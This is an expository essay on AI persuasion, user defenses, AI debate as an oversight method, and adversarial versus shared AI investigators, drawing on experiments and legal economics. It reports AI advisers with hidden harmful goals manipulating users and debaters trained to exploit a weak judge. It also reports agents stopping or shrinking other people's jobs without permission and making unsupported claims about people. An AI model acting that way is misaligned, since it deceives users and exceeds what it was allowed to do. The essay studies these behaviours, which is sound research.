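The simplest defense is to warn people beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which an AI usually argued against the participant's initial view. Some participants first read a short notice that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side. Their attitudes changed about 48% less than those of participants who didn't read it. The notice didn't significantly reduce their trust in generative AI overall. Telling them which side the AI would argue for had no detectable extra effect.

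*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.83 points. People who knew this argued back more and found the chatbot colder, but they didn't leave the conversation any sooner.

Other experiments found that AI can persuade people who know it is trying to. This was true of the voters in Lin's experiments, according to Nature Asia (2025). In *Just the Facts*, announcing the AI's intention didn't detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a "Sponsored" label, along with a briefing that the AI would promote some products. People still chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, only slightly less often than without the label.

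Ideally, warnings would make people reject weak arguments while still accepting strong ones. The conspiracy result fits that pattern, but the shopping result doesn't fit it very well. Orchinik and Rand's topics mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides, so their experiments can't show whether the warning made people more accurate or may just have made them harder to persuade.

A second AI can warn the user during the conversation, as in the Wardens experiment described earlier. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built one that appears as an animated dog and watches for tactics such as flattery and favoritism toward a brand. They tested it on 150 people who used an AI to plan a trip and research a work presentation, and that AI sometimes steered them. Without the dog, participants followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the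 moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Making people write a response to each warning didn't help further, and briefing them beforehand had no significant effect.

The failed briefing seems to contradict Orchinik and Rand, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. More surprisingly, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although the warnings had changed their choices. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time, and it was also the tactic that worked best on them. A filter that relies on users to report problems would miss most of what influences them.

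*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed defender on 488 people seeking advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. The interface labeled manipulative passages, explained the tactic and named the incentive behind it. People who saw these explanations shifted 78% less toward the AI's goal than those who didn't. In early interviews, users had mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic so far, and preferred short labels under each message. The hidden goal was always harmful, as in the Wardens experiment, so the study did not measure how much good advice people would reject if the defender raised a false alarm.

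### Two AIs advising the same person

Even these defenders mostly comment on the persuader without making a case of their own. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people in Japan talked with two AIs, one that tried to persuade and one that responded. People tended to follow when they saw the second AI give in. A filter that debates the company's AI in front of the patient could therefore harm her by conceding too easily.

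Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game resembles the contest in another way, because an organization's AI and a personal AI both advised the same player. Players gave 37% weight to the organization's number and 28% to the personal AI's. In some rounds, the organization's AI erred by design in the opposite direction from the personal AI, so that the errors would cancel. The players' average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, although the difference could have been due to chance.

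The experiment didn't test whether an organization could use the same trick to steer players toward a false number, as the drug company did in the earlier blood pressure example. Both AIs also gave scripted numbers, so neither could argue or react.

### AI debate with a human judge

Most experiments in which two AIs openly argue against each other come from research on AI oversight. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. Two AIs defend opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks a winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

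*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2022, short debates failed to help judges answer questions about a text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The patient is in a similar position to the judges in Khan's study, since the company has read trials that she hasn't.

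Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject on which people already had strong views. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, whether specific claims were true. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. Skeptical judges also did better with debate, but for them the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

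The consultancy sessions show how much an unopposed persuader can mislead a judge. The AI won 75% of the time when it argued for the truth to a judge who had started out wrong, and 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started out right. Truth had an advantage, but it was too small to rely on. The comparison is somewhat unfair to single advisers, because the researchers assigned the AI a side at random, which made it more like a persuader than an adviser loyal to the judge.

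Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on subjects that most of them knew little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again did not improve it. The judges in the debates started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing and finished not very far above it. Combining the judges' votes did better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

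Both experiments favored the defender in one respect. The two debaters were copies of the same model with the same number of turns, so they were equally skilled and neither could send far more messages than the other. A drug company's agent and a patient's agent may not be so evenly matched.

### How easily AI judges change their minds

A filter AI has to judge the persuader's arguments before it can advise anyone, and debate helps AI judges less reliably than it helps people. Carro and colleagues had several models answer the same kind of questions before and after reading debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5:

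| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Gemma would have done much better if it had ignored both debaters. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could not help them much.

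The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a false general belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 judges held such a belief, debate lowered their accuracy from 13% to 8%. A filter that imitates its user might likewise copy a mistaken belief and misread the evidence as a result. But debate corrected some misled judges that ran on other models, and Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without them. Imitation may therefore help or hurt, depending on what the filter copies.

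Asking several copies of one model isn't a good safeguard. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it (25.8% versus 17.7%). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Requiring a consensus made the copies less accurate.

Factors other than the truth may also sway an AI judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns, and that debaters tended to choose positions the judge already favored. Carro and colleagues add that in one recent project, training debaters against a weaker AI judge made the judge more accurate on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit its mistakes.

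A model that rarely changes its mind may still be a poor judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the role of legal decision-maker and showed them competing arguments. It proposes that a model too weak to compare the arguments will find both about equally convincing, so its view will barely change. The same model's view might change a lot if it heard only one side. Testing a filter on one-sided messages could therefore be misleading about how it would handle a real dispute, where it would hear both sides.

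Persuasive text can also affect an AI's work on unrelated tasks. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), AI agents that had read persuasive text later behaved differently on coding and web research tasks. On the research tasks, they did more work and collected more sources. Security tools check for suspicious instructions, so they may miss an ordinary argument on an unrelated topic.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

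A richer company can buy a better persuader, but how much that helps may depend on whether the filter already has an opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had three models of different strengths try to win over AI assistants, in 110 conversations each. When the assistant started out neutral, the strongest persuader succeeded only 6.3 percentage points more often than the weakest. The persuader's strength mattered more when the assistant already held an opinion, because changing it took better arguments. A cheap model might therefore be enough to sway a filter about an unfamiliar new drug.

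The defender's strength can also matter more than the attacker's. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) paired models of four sizes from the same family, and the largest hardly changed its beliefs regardless of which model tried to persuade it. These were small, older models, and the largest may simply have been stubborn. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026) set a lightweight model against a frontier one and found that the weaker model struggled to resist. Giving it a system for looking up suitable debating strategies narrowed the gap. This modestly supports the idea that a lightweight filter with good tools could withstand a stronger persuader, though a filter that wins debates doesn't necessarily help the listener reach the truth.

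A filter that summarizes two sides may also treat them unequally. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed political arguments from one AI to another. Arguments that people find weak lost 15 percentage points more of their content when competing with other arguments, while strong ones lost 3 points more, although this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a filter's summary might keep more of a better-written company message than of an equally truthful reply.

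*AI out-persuades expert humans* points out that even if everyone had equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A patient and a drug company could both pay for the same model and get unequal help from it.

None of these comparisons shows how much a patient's decisions would suffer if the company's AI were better than hers. Measuring that would require an experiment that varied the strength of the persuader and the filter separately, had a person make the final choice, and checked whether that choice was right.

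### Months later and many conversations later

A single conversation can have a lasting effect, but most of it fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans* followed up with 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become undetectable. According to Science News, Lin's American participants still showed an effect after a month, though it was weaker. A campaign may therefore have to keep talking to people, which favors whoever can pay for it. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, though traditional methods currently reach more people.

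The follow-up measured how the effect of one conversation faded. It did not test what happens when the persuader returns every week and the other side replies. Over repeated conversations, people might become more skeptical of the AI or come to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this over five conversations about science, logic and probability. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an always-accurate AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-accurate AI 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

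*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to recognize it. A patient whose filter has corrected false claims for years might therefore be no better at spotting them without it.

Trust that an AI earns honestly can later help it persuade people of something false. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some participants had four conversations with an AI that was always right, then a fifth in which it argued for a false answer. Its argument for the false answer moved their confidence about as much as its arguments for true and false answers did on average. Only 24 people were in this situation, and they had talked with the AI for less than half an hour beforehand. A drug company's AI could give a patient good advice for a year before misleading her about the one decision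 that mattered to the company, and her filter would have to detect the change the first time it happened.

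## Opposing advocates or one impartial investigator

In the contests so far, each side has had its own agent. A patient and a drug company could instead share one AI that works for neither, looks for evidence on both sides and reports what it finds. Courts have long faced a similar choice. In an adversarial procedure, typical of England and the United States, the parties gather and present the evidence, and a fairly passive judge decides based on it. In an inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe, the judge leads the search for facts and questions the witnesses.

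Real courts combine opposing advocates with an impartial investigator. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the difference between legal systems as a matter of degree, since European judges rely heavily on the parties for facts, and American judges may ask their own questions but rarely do. An AI system could also combine the two approaches, with a shared AI investigating while each party's agent suggests searches and disputes the results.

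### Why a single investigator may search only one side

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the best-known economic argument for advocates. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates it in a simple model that fits the drug example.

Suppose a patient is about to try the new drug for a month. One search might find evidence that it would suit her unusually well, and another might find evidence that it would harm her. She should switch outright if she sees only the favorable evidence, and stay on the old drug if she sees only the evidence of harm. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel and she should go ahead with the trial, just as she would if both had failed.

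Each search takes effort that the searcher values at $100. The patient can't see how hard anyone worked, and she can't write an enforceable contract about what counts as good evidence. But anyone can check her decision, so she pays a bonus that depends on it.

An investigator who gets a bonus only if he changes her plans has little reason to run both searches. Say each has a 30% chance of success. With one search, he changes her plans 30% of the time. With two, he does so only 42% of the time, because the second search sometimes cancels the first. The second search therefore adds just 12 percentage points to his chance of a bonus, and the bonus has to be $833 to make it worth $100 of effort. In general, if each search succeeds with probability *x*, the bonus must satisfy

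bonus × *x*(1 − 2*x*) ≥ $100

Now suppose she hires two advocates. One gets a bonus only if she switches outright, and the other only if she stays on the old drug. Each wins if his own search succeeds and the other's fails, so his bonus must satisfy

bonus × *x*(1 − *x*) ≥ $100

A bonus of $476 is enough, and on average each advocate earns exactly what his effort cost him.

| Chance that each search succeeds | Average pay, two advocates | Average pay, one investigator |
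|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $225 |
| 30% | $200 | $350 |
| 40% | $200 | $600 |
| 50% | $200 | No bonus is large enough |

The investigator in this table has to plan both searches in advance. If he can see one result before starting the next search, he will stop as soon as he finds anything, since more evidence could only cost him the bonus, so no payment that depends only on the decision will get him to do both.

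Advocates have a similar problem when evidence arrives gradually. Beniers and colleagues point out that once one side has found something, the other can at best force a draw. To keep the losing advocate searching, the patient has to pay for draws as well, but then she sometimes pays advocates who did nothing. She can avoid this by having the advocates take turns and setting the second one's bonus after seeing what the first one found. In European governments' budgeting, spending ministries similarly argue for more money before the finance ministry argues for cuts. But taking turns makes the decision slower or leaves less time for each search.

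Adding advocates can also lead each one to investigate less. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* studies experts who pay for information and can then hide it. An expert who skips a search that would have helped his case loses less when there are other experts, because their evidence will tend to move the decision maker toward the truth anyway. Each expert may therefore search less, and the decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with several, even if some of the others lean the opposite way.

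### Putting the burden of proof on the better-informed side

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument is about effort. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds an advantage to using advocates that doesn't depend on who works harder. He assumes that an arbitrator who investigates alone is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The adversarial procedure still does better, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party that is more likely to have proof.

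For example, suppose the new drug is equally likely to be better or not. If it is better, the company can prove it 90% of the time, because it ran most of the trials. If it isn't, the old drug's maker can prove that only 30% of the time. Each side shows any proof it has. When neither shows any, the chance that the new drug is better is only 12.5%, so the patient should reject the claim that it is. She is then wrong only when the new drug is better and the company can't prove it, so she is right 95% of the time.

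An impartial investigator who finds proof 60% of the time, whichever side is right, is as well informed as the two companies are on average. But when he finds nothing, the patient learns nothing about which side is right and has to guess, so she is right 80% of the time overall.

The patient needs to know which side is better informed. If she mistakenly puts the burden of proof on the old drug's maker, and accepts the claim whenever nobody disproves it, she is right only 65% of the time. In this example, the advantage also disappears if the two companies are equally well informed. If one company has a 60% chance of having proof, raising its rival's chance from 30% to 60% doesn't improve her accuracy, but raising it from 60% to 90% adds 15 points. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), an earlier version of Shin's paper, finds increasing returns of this kind from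 improving an interested party's information, but not from improving the arbitrator's.

The burden of proof can protect a poor party against a rich one. The company that paid for the trials is usually the one that could prove its claim, so a rival with no money can win by staying silent. As discussed earlier, treating silence as an admission hurts the side that can't afford to reply. A judge who considers what each side could have found avoids that mistake.

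The default matters most when nobody uncovers the decisive fact. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used laboratory proceedings of this kind to test Shin's prediction that the two systems would react differently, and to compare how each divided gains and losses between the parties.

### Two selective accounts or one average

Shin's arbitrator has to draw a fairly subtle inference from silence. The jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996) draws no such inference. It is biased, and it treats the evidence it sees as a random sample even though each side has selected its own. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. The selection neglect described earlier therefore does less damage when both opponents select evidence.

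An impartial investigator would not select evidence to favor one side, but might know less than the parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares the adversarial and inquisitorial systems as statistical methods. The adversarial method relies on the most favorable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquisitorial method takes the average of a sample. The paper finds that neither is always better.

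Whether opposing advocates or one impartial investigator gives the more accurate answer can depend on how the evidence is distributed. Suppose ten trials have measured a drug's benefit, and each result is equally likely to fall anywhere within five points of the truth. If the company shows a patient the highest result, its rival shows her the lowest, and she takes the midpoint, her typical error is about 0.6 points. If an impartial investigator gives her the average of all ten, her typical error is about 0.9 points. But if the results follow a bell curve with the same spread, results far from the truth are more common, and the midpoint's typical error rises to about 1.2 points, while the average's stays at 0.9.

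In these examples, both companies choose from the same ten trials. If the company can pick the best of 50 trials and its rival only the worst of five, the midpoint overstates the drug's benefit by about 0.7 points on average in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Averaging all the results would avoid this bias, however many trials each side paid for.

### Tullock's case against advocates

The economist Gordon Tullock thought the adversarial system was less accurate and more expensive. Zywicki, in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, quotes his main argument. Suppose that each party pays for 45% of the effort in an American trial and the government pays for 10%. One of the parties is in the wrong, so 45% of the effort goes into misleading the court and only 55% into finding the truth. If the government instead pays for 90% and each party for 5%, then 95% goes into finding the truth.

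Tullock made these numbers up, assuming that the parties spend equal amounts. If the party in the wrong spends four times as much as its opponent, the share that goes into finding the truth falls to 28% in the adversarial trial but only to 92% in the inquisitorial one. On this argument, a shared investigator is most valuable when one side is much richer.

Tullock also compared litigation to an arms race. Each dollar that a party spends improves its own chances and harms its opponent's by the same amount, so both sides spend heavily and their efforts cancel. He expected the total cost to come close to the amount in dispute. That may be too pessimistic, because with the simplest contest function, two equally matched parties who dispute $100,000 would spend $25,000 each, for a total of half the amount in dispute.

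A shared investigator would reduce that spending. Parisi finds that parties spend less when the court gives more weight to evidence it has collected itself. In the simple contest, if half the outcome depends on the investigator's findings, each party spends $12,500. Parisi also finds that the parties' evidence should count for more in socially important cases and when the court checks it carefully, and for less when litigation is expensive for the parties or when the court is good at finding evidence itself. Better AI investigators should therefore justify giving more weight to shared fact-finding.

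Tullock's argument is weakest where it treats everything the wrong side does as sabotage. The two lawyers described earlier revealed the truth even though each was only trying to win. His argument fits better when a party can bury, distort or fake evidence. He admitted that his belief that European courts are more accurate wasn't based on real data. Zywicki agrees that adversarial systems cost more to run, but thinks it is less clear which system is more accurate.

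Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, took the other side in a debate with Tullock. As Parisi summarizes it, Posner argued that the people who bear the costs and benefits of a case should shape it, and that the inquisitorial method shifts power to judges and expands the public sector.

### How a second party affects lying

In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet examine Tullock's complaint in a model where both parties know the truth and can exaggerate at a cost. Suppose the patient knows that a company gains one unit for every point it adds to the patient's estimate of its drug, and that exaggerating by *d* points costs the company *d*²/2.

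If a decision maker hears only from a company that wants a high estimate, the company exaggerates by one point, and she subtracts one point to get the truth. The company can't stop exaggerating, because she would subtract a point from an honest report too. If she also hears from a rival that wants a low estimate, she averages the two reports. Each report now moves her estimate only half as much, so each company distorts by only half a point. The distortions cancel, and she again learns the truth.

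Two parties therefore waste 0.25 units on distortion together, compared with 0.5 for one party alone. Each party also has a fixed cost of presenting its case. If that cost is below 0.25, hearing both parties costs less in total than hearing one, even though they duplicate some work. Emons and Fluet conclude that Tullock's objection holds only when the fixed cost is high.

They also find that speaking in turn can remove the lying entirely. In one equilibrium, the second party would answer any exaggeration with one of its own, so the first party gains nothing by exaggerating and both tell the truth. This can't happen with simultaneous reports, because neither party sees the other's report in time to respond. But an equilibrium with the usual half-point distortions also exists, and the parties might end up in that one.

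AI should reduce the fixed cost of making a case, which favors hearing both sides. But it also lowers the cost of exaggerating, which increases total waste in this model. If a given exaggeration costs half as much, parties exaggerate twice as far and spend twice as much in total. As in Vaccari's model, the patient can correct for the exaggeration only if she knows each party's cost of lying.

### What changes when the investigator is an AI

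The argument from *Advocates* looks much weaker for an AI. The patient had to pay human investigators by results because she couldn't observe their effort. An AI's owner can tell it to look for evidence of both benefit and harm, then check a log to see whether it did, so nobody has to offer it $833 to run a second search.

Training could recreate the same incentive. If a developer rewards a model whenever its report changes a user's decision, the model may learn to stop after finding evidence for one side. Rewarding it for finding good evidence would be safer, if whoever gives the reward can recognize such evidence. For human agents, *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans still cost less than impartial agents when pay can depend on the information they provide. That saving matters little if the impartial agent doesn't need wages.

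Shin's argument holds up better because it concerns what each side knows. However hard a shared AI works, it may not know about the patient's side effects or the company's unpublished trials. It could put the burden of proof on the company by asking for its complete records and treating a refusal as a bad sign, but this works only if the AI can tell what records should exist. If the AI had a legal right to inspect the records, the company's private information would matter much less.

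Tullock's case for the inquisitorial judge also needs changes if the judge is an AI. He argued that the judge would avoid wasteful inquiries because he had to sit through them himself. Tedium wouldn't stop an AI from hearing another hundred witnesses, so its owner would have to limit it in some other way, such as by giving it a fixed computing budget. The owner could then influence the result by deciding which questions get more of that budget.

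The AI debate experiments described earlier can't settle the choice between these systems, because they didn't test an impartial investigator.

### Separate agents with a shared resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent for everyone with one agent per person more directly, though its experiments involve shared resources instead of disputed facts. In the first experiment, between 4 and 16 researchers each wanted an AI agent to run a set of jobs, but there wasn't enough computing budget for all the jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible total. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message one another, teams of Claude Opus 5 scored 30% and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12%. A single agent serving everyone scored 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5.

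Many of the separate agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission.

Another experiment was closer to fact-finding. Urgent patients contacted a full clinic, and each patient's agent had to get an appointment in time and have the displaced patient rebooked. In some versions, the facts about a patient's condition came in over several calls. In those versions, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the shared agent. Missing information was usually not the problem, since in 80% of the cases where the patient missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

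Agents also acted before reading what others had sent them. When groups of people ordered food or booked a trip together, someone's special request reached the agent that completed the order in at least 94% of cases, but the text that agent was working from included the request only 47% to 67% of the time. In more than half of these runs, Claude agents made claims about people that their information didn't support, according to an AI judge whose labels the researchers didn't check against human ones.

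Several of these problems had fairly simple solutions. Clear instructions to the clinic agents, such as telling them to book an urgent patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% across all versions, well above the shared agent's 84.3%. For the group orders, the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams then honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns with no changes.

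These results suggest that separate agents can do badly even when they aren't trying to mislead anyone, and that good procedures may matter more than the number of agents. They don't show that a shared agent would do better in a persuasion contest. The users' requests competed, but useful compromises existed, and the shared agent could take each request at face value. A drug company, by contrast, would have a reason to distort evidence that it knew a shared investigator would read.

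### Who would control a shared investigator

A shared investigator could make wealth matter less. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always has a lower social cost for any level of justice. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, individual wealth largely limits that spending, which can lead to large inequalities. Similarly, a public AI could search as hard for a poor patient as for a rich one, and could look for evidence about cheap treatments that no company wants to study.

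The drawback of a single shared investigator is that a company would gain a great deal by corrupting it. Suppose a million patients rely on the investigator, 30% of them would do better on the new drug, and the company earns $500 from each one who switches. An accurate investigator leads 300,000 to switch. If the company secretly controlled the investigator and all the patients trusted it, the company would gain another 700,000 customers, worth $350 million. If the patients were spread evenly over ten independent agents, corrupting one would bring in only $35 million. Ten agents running on the same model might offer little protection, though, because anyone who altered the model could affect them all.

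Medieval courts faced a similar danger. Parisi cites an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that France adopted state-employed judges because powerful litigants could bribe or threaten local decision makers, while England was more peaceful and could rely on juries. On this account, a greater risk of coercion calls for both more protection and more control by the state.

State control of the investigator works less well when the state is a party to the dispute. A government that wants people to accept a new tax or drop a complaint against the police has reason to influence the investigator. A technology company has the same conflict of interest when the AI has to assess its products. In a private dispute, both parties could choose the investigator together, as they often choose an arbitrator. But a million patients can't easily negotiate with a drug company over which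 AI to use.

Control of the investigator could also be divided, with one body funding it and another choosing its model and instructions. Each party's own AI could then read the search log, request missing searches and challenge the conclusions. This would bring back some of the duplicated effort Tullock criticized, and a rich company could still afford more challenges than a patient. But both sides would start from the same record, and the patient's AI would need only enough resources to check the investigator's work, not to repeat it.

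## Disagreement when each side's AI screens out opposing evidence

A shared investigator gives both sides the same record to argue about, but when each person relies on their own filter AI, two people with the same question may see almost no evidence in common. Such filters could divide society, as many people fear, but that depends on whether people know what their filters leave out and on what counts as division.

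### Three meanings of polarization

Polarization can mean that people's beliefs diverge. The 2024 paper *Belief patterns with information processing* uses a strict version of this definition, in which people have access to the same information but interpret it in ways that push their beliefs further apart. Polarization can also mean persistent disagreement, where a gap in beliefs never closes however much evidence arrives, or it can mean that people's actions diverge. Two patients who put the chance that a new drug is better at 48% and 52% nearly agree, but one stays on the old drug and the other switches. Patients at 55% and 95% both switch, even though they disagree much more.

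A society can become more polarized as its members become better informed. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2023) studies people who get some of their news from friends and end up certain of one of two answers. It measures polarization as four times the share who believe one answer multiplied by the share who believe the other. If the share who know the truth rises from 10% to 50%, polarization rises from 0.36 to its maximum of 1.

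### Why a rational person may want a like-minded adviser

In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational person may choose biased advice even if it is no easier to get than other advice and she doesn't enjoy hearing it more. This can happen because advice often reduces a complex question to a simple recommendation.

Suppose the evidence on a new drug can be favorable, mixed or unfavorable. The chances are 50%, 40% and 10% if the drug is better, and 10%, 40% and 50% if it isn't. Two honest advisers see the evidence, but each can only tell the patient "switch" or "stay". The cautious adviser says "switch" only when the evidence is favorable, and the eager one says "switch" unless the evidence is unfavorable.

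A skeptical patient who starts at 30% should switch only on favorable evidence. The cautious adviser tells her exactly when the evidence is favorable, so she is right 78% of the time. When the eager adviser says "switch", the evidence may be mixed, so her probability rises only to about 44% and she stays on the old drug. With him she is right 70% of the time, the same as with no advice. An enthusiastic patient who starts at 70% prefers the eager adviser for the same reason.

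Wing Suen's *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) points out that advice from such like-minded sources tends to reinforce people's existing beliefs. When the evidence is mixed, the skeptic hears "stay" and drops to 19%, while the enthusiast hears "switch" and rises to 81%. The gap grows from 40 points to 62, although their advisers saw the same evidence and everyone reasoned correctly. When the evidence isn't mixed, the advisers agree and the gap shrinks to 13 points. Averaged over both cases, the gap falls to about 32 points. But Suen finds that the bias can become permanent if information is costly.

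A like-minded adviser can still change someone's mind. Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is especially informative. In the example, hearing "switch" from the cautious adviser raises the skeptic's estimate from 30% to 68%.

People may also overrate sources that agree with them. In *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (2008), Wing Suen notes that people use their own priors to judge who is well informed. Suppose a source is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or someone who guesses at random. If the source says the new drug is no better, the skeptic thinks there is a 58% chance it is an expert. If it says the drug is better, she puts that chance at 38%.

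The case for choosing a like-minded AI to filter evidence is weaker, because an AI can report how strong the evidence is. With that information, the patient could use either adviser equally well. But someone who reads only the top line of a summary still gets a coarse recommendation.

### One item of news a day

Filtering has a very different effect from being unaware of it. Suppose a claim is true and one news item about it appears each day. An item favors the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so a favorable item multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 and an unfavorable one divides them by 1.5. A filter drops each favorable item with probability *d* and passes on all the unfavorable ones.

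A receiver who ignores the filtering drifts toward the false belief if she sees more unfavorable items than favorable ones:

0.6(1 − *d*) < 0.4, so *d* > 1/3

This table shows a typical 100 days for someone who starts at 50%:

| Favorable items dropped | Favorable items seen | Unfavorable items seen | Belief if she ignores the filtering | Belief if she knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 99.97% | 99.97% |
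| One in five | 48 | 40 | 96% | 99.97% |
| One in three | 40 | 40 | 50% | 99.97% |
| Half | 30 | 40 | 2% | 99.97% |

The last column never changes because a day without news is as informative as the item the filter dropped. Such a day has probability 0.6*d* if the claim is true and 0.4*d* if it is false, a ratio of 1.5, which is the same as for a favorable item. She doesn't need to know *d*, as long as she knows that an item comes every day and that the filter drops only favorable ones.

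A second person has a filter that instead drops half of the unfavorable items. If both people ignore the filtering, the second becomes practically certain that the claim is true, while the first gives it a 2% probability. They agree if both know their filters' rules.

Real news is less regular. If an item arrives on only half of days and the filter drops every favorable one, silence may just mean that nothing happened. A receiver who knows this still approaches the truth, but at a little under two-thirds of the speed she would without a filter. Even a small underestimate of how often news arrives can mislead her. If she thinks it arrives on fewer than about 40% of days, she reads too little into silence and drifts toward the false belief.

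Bowen and colleagues find the same pattern in news shared among friends. Some friends share only items that support one side, and everyone knows which friends do this. People who also know how often their friends receive news eventually learn the truth. But if they slightly underestimate that frequency, and the news is unreliable enough, they become certain of whatever most of their one-sided friends believe.

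More accurate information helps because a filter has to hide more of it to mislead an unaware receiver. If each item in the daily example were right 90% of the time, the filter would have to drop 89% of the favorable ones, compared with a third when each item is right 60% of the time. Bowen and colleagues suggest using news aggregators to improve accuracy. When each item is right 60% of the time, a summary that reports which way most of three items point is right 65% of the time, and a filter would have to drop 46% of the favorable summaries.

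Improving the news can increase polarization at first if most people start out wrong and only some of them learn the truth. Having more friends can also increase polarization if the share of one-sided friends stays the same.

Bowen and colleagues apply their model to American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans thought that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so. Simulations with modest misperceptions and slightly unbalanced groups of friends reproduce the broad pattern. This makes the explanation plausible, but Bowen and colleagues accept that other forces probably contributed too.

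### When shared evidence reduces disagreement

People who disagree can usually expect shared evidence to bring them closer. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that each person expects new information to move the other's belief toward their own prior, and better information to move it further.

For instance, suppose a skeptic at 30% and an enthusiast at 70% are about to see the same test result. The skeptic expects the result to lower the enthusiast's probability, on average, to about 69% if the test is right 60% of the time, and to 46% if it is right 90% of the time. The enthusiast expects the skeptic's probability to rise by the same amounts, so both expect to disagree less.

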